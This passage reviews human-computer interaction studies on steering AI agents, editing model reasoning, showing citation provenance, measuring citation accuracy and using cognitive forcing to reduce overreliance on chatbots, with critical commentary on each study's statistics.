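In a study with 16 researchers, Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a chat tool did and was no harder to use. Both tools ran on the same agent, so a better model cannot explain the difference. Which tool was more useful depended on the task. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simple feedback from programmers raised an agent's accuracy on Olympiad-style programming problems from 0 to over 85 per cent. Correcting an agent midway can evidently help a lot when the person knows the subject, though that result is from early 2024 or earlier and today's agents need less help with such problems.

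### Correcting the reasoning behind a decision

Many decisions depend more on what the model assumes about the person than on the sequence of steps. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that lets people edit a model's chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 writes the reasoning, and GPT-4o organises it into a tree of topics. If someone asks where to travel for spring break, one branch may cover beaches and another cheaper options. When the reasoning contains a guess about the user's budget, Hippo pauses and displays a question about it for the user.

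In Hippo, the user can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any part of the reasoning tree. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer using the edited reasoning instead of the original. An edit may have less influence than it seems to, because displayed reasoning need not be the cause of an answer. Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that relate to each sentence of the answer, but it matches them by meaning, so the highlighting does not show which reasoning led to the sentence.

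Pang and colleagues compared the tree with the same kind of reasoning shown as ordinary text, which people could also edit. The 16 participants, all regular chatbot users, considered two dilemmas: whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resented help, and whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. They rated each version on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Editable text | Editable tree |
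|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The differences in control and awareness are statistically significant. The difference in confidence is barely significant (*p* = 0.049), which is weak evidence in a study that tested nine ratings. The last two differences could be due to chance.

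People could edit the reasoning in both versions, so being able to edit was not enough to make them feel in control. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Only four people added their own experiences or opinions to it. With the tree, everyone responded to the tool's questions, but people still rarely made unprompted changes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking the right question at the right moment, which a chatbot could also do.

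The dilemmas have no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven people felt more cautious about the final answer after using the tree, and seven felt less cautious. One of those who felt less cautious trusted the answer because they had worked on the reasoning and expected the answer to match their feedback. That is a good reason to think that the answer reflects their views, but it does not make the model's factual claims more likely to be true.

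Business decisions often start from a long report, and the user can check the reasoning against it. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system from Tableau, the data-visualisation company owned by Salesforce. The system takes a report and a question and works through eight elements of critical thinking, including the goal, the assumptions, other points of view and the likely consequences. The user can correct each element before the model generates the next.

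In their example, a student is choosing a career in technology with the help of a 290-page report on the future of jobs. The system marks his goal as imprecise and suggests a more specific version, which he accepts. It then lists the model's assumptions and switches off those that the report contradicts or hardly supports. One of these is about how quickly a person can master technical skills. The student reads the contradicting passage, decides that his own situation matters more and switches the assumption back on. Only assumptions that are switched on affect the later elements.

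Thirteen people used Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro, a strong reasoning model of 2025, for another, and produced a written rationale for each. Raters who did not know which tool a person had used judged the Criticality rationales better. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about control, because the raters assessed something people produced. But a well-argued rationale can support a bad decision. Criticality also leads its users through assumptions, alternatives and consequences, and drafts a summary that covers them, so its users were likely to mention what raters look for.

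### Writing in a shared editor

Writing involves the same choice between a thread and a lasting object. A chatbot typically returns a finished text, which the user copies into a document. Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025), in *Beyond chat*, put a chat window beside an editor that both the person and the model could write in. They tested it in June 2023 with 23 visitors to an event at a Sydney museum, who wrote short science-fiction stories with GPT-3.5. Eleven used the editor and the chat window, and twelve used only the chat window.

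People with the editor agreed more strongly that the story contained their own words and less strongly that the AI had done most of the work, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers did not count how many words each person wrote. In their comments, people with only the chat window tended to say they had supplied ideas and instructions. One compared it to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake, and said the result did not feel like their own work. People with the editor more often wrote something first and then asked the model to improve it.

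In August 2024, another 25 people tried an improved version with GPT-4o, and 20 of them described the experience as highly enjoyable. The study had no comparison group, though participants compared the tool favourably with ChatGPT from memory. The paper therefore has little evidence for its claim that editors "enhance human involvement and agency".

Some participants could not tell which parts of the text the model had changed, and one had to reread the whole text slowly to find the edits. When a chatbot returns a new version, the user knows to check all of it, but a model that edits a shared document can change one word in the middle of a paragraph the user has already approved. Word processors solved this problem by marking changes, and several participants asked for the same feature.

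The editor lets people contribute but does not require them to, and those who left most of the writing to the model said the editor made no difference to them.

### Several answers side by side

In all these designs, the person corrects one line of work. Another way to improve judgement is to show several outputs at once. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can lead to different answers, but a chat window shows only one of them. Suppose that a model would recommend one supplier in 70 per cent of runs and another supplier in the rest. A user who asks once will see a confident case for one of them and have no idea that the model could as easily have argued for the other. Five runs side by side would reveal the disagreement about 83 per cent of the time, since

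1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.83

Finding rarer alternatives takes more runs. If an idea turns up in 5 per cent of answers, the chance that none of ten answers includes it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Someone who generates ten story openings may therefore get ten slight variations on the model's most common one.

Luminate, built by Suh and colleagues, deals with this by having the model vary its responses systematically. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that the model first lists dimensions along which its responses could differ, then writes responses according to those dimensions. For a story, the dimensions might be the narrator, the tone and the setting. Three options for each give 27 combinations. If first person is one of the narrator options, a third of the stories will use it, even if the model would rarely choose it by itself. The user sees a range of stories and also learns which choices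 are available. However, the model also chooses the dimensions, so the 27 stories won't show the user any dimension it leaves out.

People comparing many outputs also need a place to put them. Sensecape, an earlier system by the same group, arranges text from a model as a diagram of linked boxes, at several levels of detail. Someone learning about electric cars could keep a box on batteries next to one on charging, open either for more detail and still see how they relate. Feng and colleagues point out that such canvases suit free exploration but lack the order that a person and an agent need to carry out a plan together.

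Branches are useful when an analysis depends on a debatable choice. An analyst could rank the Korean dramas once with the extreme vote counts and once without them. If the same titles come out on top, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, the result needs a caveat. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) reports on a data-analysis tool that keeps such branches visible on a timeline and links every finding to the data behind it. Its users gave it significantly higher ratings for exploring alternatives, revisiting their reasoning and defending their conclusions. They also stopped to reflect more often and more evenly through the session.

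A high rating for exploring alternatives shows that people felt able to explore, but not that they considered a wider range of ideas. To measure the range, researchers would have to count the distinct ideas each person looked at. They would also have to compare people, because if the model gives everybody similar options, each person could see more ideas than before and still end up with the same few as everyone else.

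Agreement among many runs also does not make an answer right. Before their experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran each of their six tasks ten times with each of their three tools, and none of the 180 runs produced a correct result. A screen showing all the answers might have shown some disagreement, but the most common answer would always have been wrong.

### Controls made for one task

Criticality also generates some of the controls that the student uses. The model proposes career options and the criteria for comparing them, and the system displays these as a table with a slider for the weight of each criterion. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows what the sliders are for:

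| | Pay | Ease of learning | Total if pay counts 6 and ease 4 | Total if pay counts 4 and ease 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career A | 8 | 4 | 64 | 56 |
| Career B | 5 | 7 | 58 | 62 |

A chatbot might just recommend career A. With the sliders, the student can find out that the recommendation depends on how much he cares about pay, without having to think of asking.

Some chat products can also answer a question by writing a small interactive program, such as a mortgage calculator with sliders for the interest rate and the length of the loan. The controls reduce the gulf of envisioning by showing users what they can change. Participants in Ocampo and colleagues' second study asked for similar help in the form of suggested actions and menus, and one said it was hard to know what the AI could do.

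A generated control can also mislead. If the model omits job security, the table will have no slider for it, but the two totals will look just as exact. The scores also come partly from the model, so a user who adjusts only the weights may be refining a calculation whose inputs are wrong. A factory manager who opens the same dashboard every morning learns where it is unreliable, but an interface made for one question is new to everyone who uses it.

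### More to read and more interruptions

All these designs put more on the screen than a plain answer does. Participants found Phasewise significantly more overwhelming than chat, and one complained about assumptions for columns irrelevant to their question. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that draws the logical structure of an essay's argument as the user writes. Early users found the diagram clear but "complex".

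Stepwise gives users less to read at once but interrupts them more often. Some participants also disliked approving a step without knowing what would come next. For instance, an analyst who agrees to delete rows with missing prices may find two steps later that they needed those rows to count the products. Kazemitabaar and colleagues call this premature commitment.

Hippo's first version asked users for confirmation at every point in the tree, and they soon lost patience. A revised version stopped only where the model seemed to need information from the user, but people got annoyed when two branches produced nearly the same question, so Hippo began filtering out repeats. One participant still took the frequent questions as a sign that the model was not very good. A neuroscientist who later tried Hippo for his own work found that it stopped where the model was unsure rather than where he had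 something to add.

### Plans approved without being read

People who are frequently asked for approval can also learn to click through the requests. Of the 16 people in the Hippo study, nine said they looked at a model's reasoning in no more than three out of ten uses, and two never looked. With the plain-text version, one participant spent less than a minute skimming the reasoning. A user's recorded approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered it.

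Even careful readers may be unable to judge a plan, because it is usually shorter and vaguer than the work it describes. "Clean the ratings column", for example, could describe a correct procedure or a faulty one. Some participants in the data-analysis experiment ran the plan unedited because it left out how the model would calculate something. Another participant expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable. Many preferred to see a result first and work backwards from anything odd in it.

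Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that a tool should attempt the whole task first and offer detailed control afterwards. This gives people something concrete to check for problems. It is safe for analysing a copy of a table, where a bad attempt wastes only time, but not for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because the user sees the result too late to prevent the harm. For such actions, a specific request that names the recipients or files is easier to judge than a general plan.

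Criticality makes approval easier still. When it finds a weakness in the user's goal, the user can generate an improved version with one click and accept it with another. In the formative study for the system, four of five professionals preferred direct recommendations like these to questions that would make them think. The recommendations save effort, but a user who accepts every one ends up with a goal that the model wrote and that the same system marked with green icons.

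### Agents that work for hours

The participants in these experiments supervised tasks that took minutes. An agent that takes one step every 20 seconds completes 720 steps in four hours, and a person who spends 30 seconds reading each step would need six hours. Even a well-designed tree or document cannot make it practical to read every step.

Checking a random sample also works less well for an agent's steps than for one of Elicit's tables, where one wrong cell suggests that others in its column may be wrong too. An agent's steps are all different, and one early mistake, such as loading last year's data, can ruin everything that depends on it while the other 719 steps look fine.

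The user therefore has to decide how often to look. Suppose that a check takes *c* minutes and finds any error, that the agent makes a serious error every *m* minutes on average, and that all work after an error is wasted until the next check. With a check every *T* minutes, the time lost per minute of work is about

*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*)

The first term is the time spent on checking. The second is the wasted work, because an error happens on average halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when

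*T* = √(2*cm*)

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent goes wrong every four hours, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 5 × 240), or about 49 minutes. This assumes that a minute of the agent's time is worth as much as a minute of the user's. If the user values the agent's time at only a tenth of their own, the best interval rises to about 2 hours and 35 minutes. So it can be sensible to leave an agent alone for long periods when its time is worth little, provided that its mistakes waste only that time. The calculation does not apply to actions that someone has to check beforehand, such as making a payment or publishing a report.

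It also assumes that a short check will find the error, which depends on what the user sees. A short check is unlikely to find it in a log of 720 steps. The user would have a better chance with a page that lists the data the agent used, the assumptions it has made since the last check and the results that depend on each. If an assumption is wrong, the agent can then redo only the affected work and keep the rest, including the user's earlier corrections. The participants who lost their edits in Stepwise and Phasewise had asked for this, and it becomes more valuable as runs get longer.

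## Showing the evidence for each claim

A page that ties an agent's results to the data behind them is one kind of provenance display. Most people know a simpler kind, the links attached to a chatbot's answer. These displays differ in how much text each reference covers. If the links come in a list at the end, a reader who doubts one sentence may have to open all of them. A citation after each sentence narrows the search to one or two documents, and some interfaces also show the relevant passage. But a sentence can make several claims. "Creatine improved word recall and attention" makes two, and the cited paper may support only the one about recall. Claim-by-claim matching checks the support for each claim separately.

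*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine chat products in July 2025. All nine cited sources within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek gave 2.1. Claude gave exactly ten every time, probably because of a fixed setting.

### How PaperTrail matches claims

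Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a system that matches claims in a chatbot's answers with claims in research papers. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the model goes through each paper one paragraph at a time and lists its claims. Each claim must be a single checkable statement that makes sense alone. Software then finds the sentences in the paper that most resemble the claim and stores them as its evidence.
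2. When a user asks a question, the model reads the papers and writes an ordinary answer of up to 300 words. A separate call to the model splits the answer into claims and evidence, and software locates them in the text.
3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question. The model then pairs each claim in the answer with any paper claim that makes the same assertion.

In an invented example, a user asks whether creatine improves memory, and the source is a single trial. The answer is "Creatine improved word recall after six weeks. It also improved attention."

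| Claim | In the answer | In the paper | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatine improved word recall after six weeks | Yes | Yes | A teal card with the paper's claim and evidence |
| Creatine improved attention | Yes | No | A claim marked as unsupported |
| Recall improved only in people over 65 | No | Yes | A red card under "Claims omitted from answer" |
| Most participants were vegetarians | No | Yes | Another red card |

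A coverage bar shows that the answer includes one of the paper's three relevant claims. The red card about age is the most useful part of the display. Although incomplete, the answer's first sentence is accurate, so a reader who followed an ordinary citation to the supporting passage would have no reason to look for an age restriction.

The labels can be wrong. The matching prompt tells the model to accept minor differences in "specificity", so it might mark a broad claim that recall improved as supported when the paper claimed this only for people over 65. The system may also mark a claim as unsupported because it failed to extract that claim from the paper. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, the extraction step recovered 88 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give no such figure for the matching step. Readers also have to judge whether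 a red card matters, because a 300-word answer about several papers has to leave out most of their content.

### Lower trust, similar drafts

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA, most of whom had at least six years of professional experience. Each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four unfamiliar papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other, where clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions in both versions.

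| | Source citations | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they felt** | | | |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| **What they did** | | | |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Clicks on the evidence | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |

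Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit the draft significantly more or less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the difference in clicks "marginally significant", though at *p* = 0.137 it could easily be chance.

An experiment with 26 people could miss a moderate change in editing, so the result doesn't show that PaperTrail had no effect. The tool it was compared with was also better than many chat products, which provide only a link and leave the reader to find the passage. However, the results exclude 12 people who completed the study. Some had rushed through without using the tools, and others had found the system too slow to engage with. People like them would also use such a tool in practice, and they would probably check less than the 26 did.

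### What counting edits leaves out

The similarity score is the study's measure of reliance:

reliance = 1 − *D*/*N*

*D* is the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, and *N* is the number of words in the longer version. Before counting, software removes common words such as "the" and reduces the rest to their basic forms, so changing "optimise" to "optimised" doesn't count.

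Suppose 150 words remain. If one person corrects "rises" to "falls" in a claim about a cost, that single change reverses the conclusion, but the score is 0.99. If another person rewords 60 words without changing the meaning, the score is 0.60. By this measure, the person who only polished the prose relied on the model less than the person who found the error.

A high score may mean that someone accepted errors, had a good draft or ran out of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that some people may have left the draft alone because they trusted PaperTrail to alert them to problems. Nobody graded the final texts, so these explanations can't be told apart. Nobody measured how accurate the model's answers were either, so it is unclear whether the loss of trust was justified.

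### Why doubt did not lead to more editing

More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and any question outside a prepared set took about 90 seconds to answer. One participant said they relied on the AI more because of the time limit. PaperTrail gave people more evidence without clearly reducing the effort needed to verify claims. But the same time limit applied to both versions, so it better explains why people edited little overall than why PaperTrail made no difference.

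Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several other explanations. Learning a new interface may have taken attention away from editing. The detailed display may have reassured people about the system as a whole while making them doubt the model. It may also have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so that opposite reactions cancelled out in the averages. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. The researchers also note that participants never learned whether their edits had improved the text, so they couldn't find out which doubts were worth acting on.

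The test's design suggests another reason. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, but participants were editing a separate, unmarked draft. To correct a sentence in the draft, they had to suspect it, ask the chatbot about it, inspect the marked answer and then make the correction. Participants who came to trust the model less still had to work out which sentences to change, so a fairer test would mark claims in the draft itself.

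### Explanations persuade, sources can contradict

Many chatbot answers include both an explanation and links, and people react to the two differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American online participants eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a reply from an assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared the replies in advance with ChatGPT-4o and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants did not know that half of the replies were wrong. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta.

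| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

When answers had no explanation or links, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

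When the researchers asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, it produced a fluent explanation. A model can do this for either answer, so an explanation is little evidence that an answer is right. A reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds. A source was normally written by someone else before the question was asked, so it can contradict the model. For example, a page of population figures shows that Brazil has about half of South America's people, even if the model gives a different answer.

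An explanation can still contain signs that its answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 per cent of the inconsistent explanations and 83 per cent of the consistent ones. The researchers did not plan these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

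An older experiment showed how much harm a convincing explanation can do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and gave the right verdict 78 per cent of the time. The table shows how often four of the five groups judged claims correctly when the explanation was right and when it was wrong.

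| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | not given | 87% | 43% |

Explanations seemed as good as passages overall and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. Showing both took as long as showing the passages alone and gave no reliable improvement over either. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A fifth group saw one explanation for the claim and another against it. They were right on 56 per cent of the claims where the single explanation was wrong, but on only 73 per cent of those where it was right.

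Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern with a better model, but their assistant was wrong half the time, much more often than current models are. They note that links alone may be the worse choice when the model is far more accurate than the user. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get about 69 per cent of questions right with links alone, 72 per cent with an explanation alone and 74 per cent with both. Links alone would beat an explanation alone only if the assistant was right less than about 75 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90 per cent assistant would get 90 per cent right, so a display that only makes people more suspicious could do more harm than good.

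### Links that people do not open

Sources can correct a wrong answer only if people read them. Every participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment got four replies with links, but 189 of the 308 never opened one, and only 45 opened links in all four. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who saw links but opened none. More careful people may be more likely to open links, which could explain part of this gap. People who opened a link still gave the wrong answer in most cases, although the sources were real and relevant.

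How often people check sources also depends on the setting. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. They checked sources about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment. They knew a researcher was watching, and many had asked for the sources.

Ouyang and Narechania found even less checking when 12 undergraduates tried the nine chat products. The students were asked to judge the answers' accuracy, but even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over only about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for products with poor references. The study was small and preliminary, and cursor movements do not show everything people read. But the results are consistent with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which hardly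 any of the websites people opened came from the chatbot's own links.

An unopened link can still affect what people believe. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible if it had sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Average confidence was 5.50 when Theta was right and gave links. Some of the people who were confident after seeing a wrong answer had used the links to reject it, but most people had agreed with it.

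### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates these two failures. A program can test whether a link opens, but someone has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. Software extracted each cited claim and tried to open its link. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for four of the models.

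| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |

Across the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the cited sources supported between 39 and 77 per cent of the claims that cited them. Readers who open a link and only glance at the page would miss most of the unsupported claims, because the page is usually about the right subject.

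When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. They tested only two models this way, but the result is worrying for deep research agents, whose main attraction is that they read so much.

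These figures may be too pessimistic. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The paper describes 130 research questions, but its reported success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. An unsupported claim may still be true, with its evidence on another page.

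Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark, based on questions from Perplexity users, in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so the lower 2026 score does not show that citations have got worse.

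Checking even a few claims can reveal that a report is badly sourced. If 48 per cent of its cited claims are supported, a reader who checks three at random has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. If 77 per cent are supported, the chance is 54 per cent.

### How much to show

Showing evidence for every claim can make a display too dense to use. One participant called PaperTrail "cluttered" on a small laptop, and its nested windows sometimes left room for only a line or two of text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing something simple at first, such as the coverage bar, and letting users open the details when they need them. A tool could also give plain links for easy questions and save the full display for complex or controversial ones.

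Another option is to mark only the claims that seem to lack support. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and that the matching step flags 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the supported ones. It then flags 16 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones, so the reader has 24 claims to check instead of 100. The other 76 include 4 unsupported claims, which a reader will accept if they treat unflagged claims as verified.

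If the model improves until only 2 claims in 100 are unsupported, the same matching step flags about 11 of the 100, and fewer than 2 of those flags are correct. People who keep finding that flagged claims are fine will probably stop checking them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose a lenient threshold for flagging evidence partly to avoid this fatigue, but it also lets more errors through. As models make fewer mistakes, the matching step has to become more accurate, or most of its warnings will be false alarms.

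## Interfaces that make the user think first

Evidence helps only the users who look at it, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. Other designs try to get users thinking before they see an answer. An interface can ask for the user's own answer first, or show the model's answer only after a delay or on request. It can also offer questions and objections instead of an answer, or have the model comment on the user's written reasoning. Most of these are forms of cognitive forcing.

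One motive for such designs comes from a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of critical thinking among people who use generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more, according to the summary in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). But these are self-reports, and people who have stopped checking may not notice that they have. Experiments that plant wrong answers give stronger evidence.

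### Trick questions with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such questions. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

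The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, so some participants would have written "10 cents" without help. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the chatbot got 46 per cent right. People with it got 71 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers, but only 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones, about 14 points lower than people without it. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 against 65 out of 100), although about half of its answers were wrong.

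Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. The experiments do not depend on that theory and do little to test it. Nobody observed participants' thinking, so someone who copied an answer without thinking looks the same in the data as someone who read the justification and found it convincing.

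In the third experiment, 450 online participants could use the chatbot on all but one question. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they had been right. When they asked the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers. People can evidently become more selective even when the chatbot's answers are not withheld. However, the same group received both pay and feedback, so it is unclear which made the difference, and outside an experiment people seldom learn right away that they were wrong.

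### Holding back the suggestion

Research on cognitive forcing with AI usually starts from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which did not use a language model. In the experiment, 199 American online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

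The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** the participant saw the suggestion only after clicking a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the participant looked at a message about processing for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The table compares the two groups of designs with working alone.

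| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people using them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, which is a little surprising because clicking a button takes much less thought than committing to an answer.

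Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages suggest that people in the forcing designs were right more often when the AI was wrong, but less often when it was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the first two rows imply that when it was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72 per cent of the time, and people in the forcing designs about 67 per cent. These two percentages are rough because they come from rounded averages.

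Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more mentally demanding. Across the whole group, trust and preference were only slightly lower, and the differences could be due to chance. Both fell reliably among people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mostly helps people who like to think hard, and so widens the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is thin. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent in this group and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. But on finding the right ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points.

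### Disclaimers, doubtful words and missing answers

With language models, designers can also add friction by changing the wording of the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three such changes with about 400 American online workers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice that GPT-4o had generated beforehand and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

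One group got the plain advice, which named an answer and explained it. A second group got the same advice with a reminder at the end to verify it. For a third group, the researchers coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group got an argument that never stated its answer, or, for the jars, a calculation with the last step missing. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

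| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Uncertain words coloured | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Colouring the words and withholding the answer both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People in both groups also switched to right advice less often, though these decreases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer seemed to help people both resist wrong advice and switch to right advice. The researchers conclude that a fixed message can work better than more specialised methods.

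That conclusion needs caution. The ratio of good switches to bad ones, which combines the two rows, was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.54 with the answer withheld. Only the first differs significantly from plain advice (*p* = 0.04, against 0.09 for the second), but the two ratios are nearly the same. The result also depends on two questions, and it did not recur with the jars, where no change improved the balance between good and bad reliance. Withholding the last step there cut reliance on good advice from 91 to 67 per cent by the loosest measure, which counts any movement towards the advice. None of the three changes made final answers more accurate on either task.

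Coloured words also don't reliably mark errors. They show the model's uncertainty about its wording, which can be high for a true statement and low for a false one. People who saw the coloured text rated the advice as significantly less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring than people who saw plain text. A disclaimer takes almost no time to read, but each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers expect its effect to fade because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

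Thinking for longer did not guarantee better decisions either. People who had to work out the missing answer spent the most time on the advice relative to the question, and people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long as those who got plain advice.

### When the model becomes available

An interface can also control when a person may use a chatbot during a longer task. Zhi and colleagues had 393 American online participants play a city councillor. A company that had contaminated the city's water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or unreliable, and wrote an essay to justify accepting or refusing the offer.

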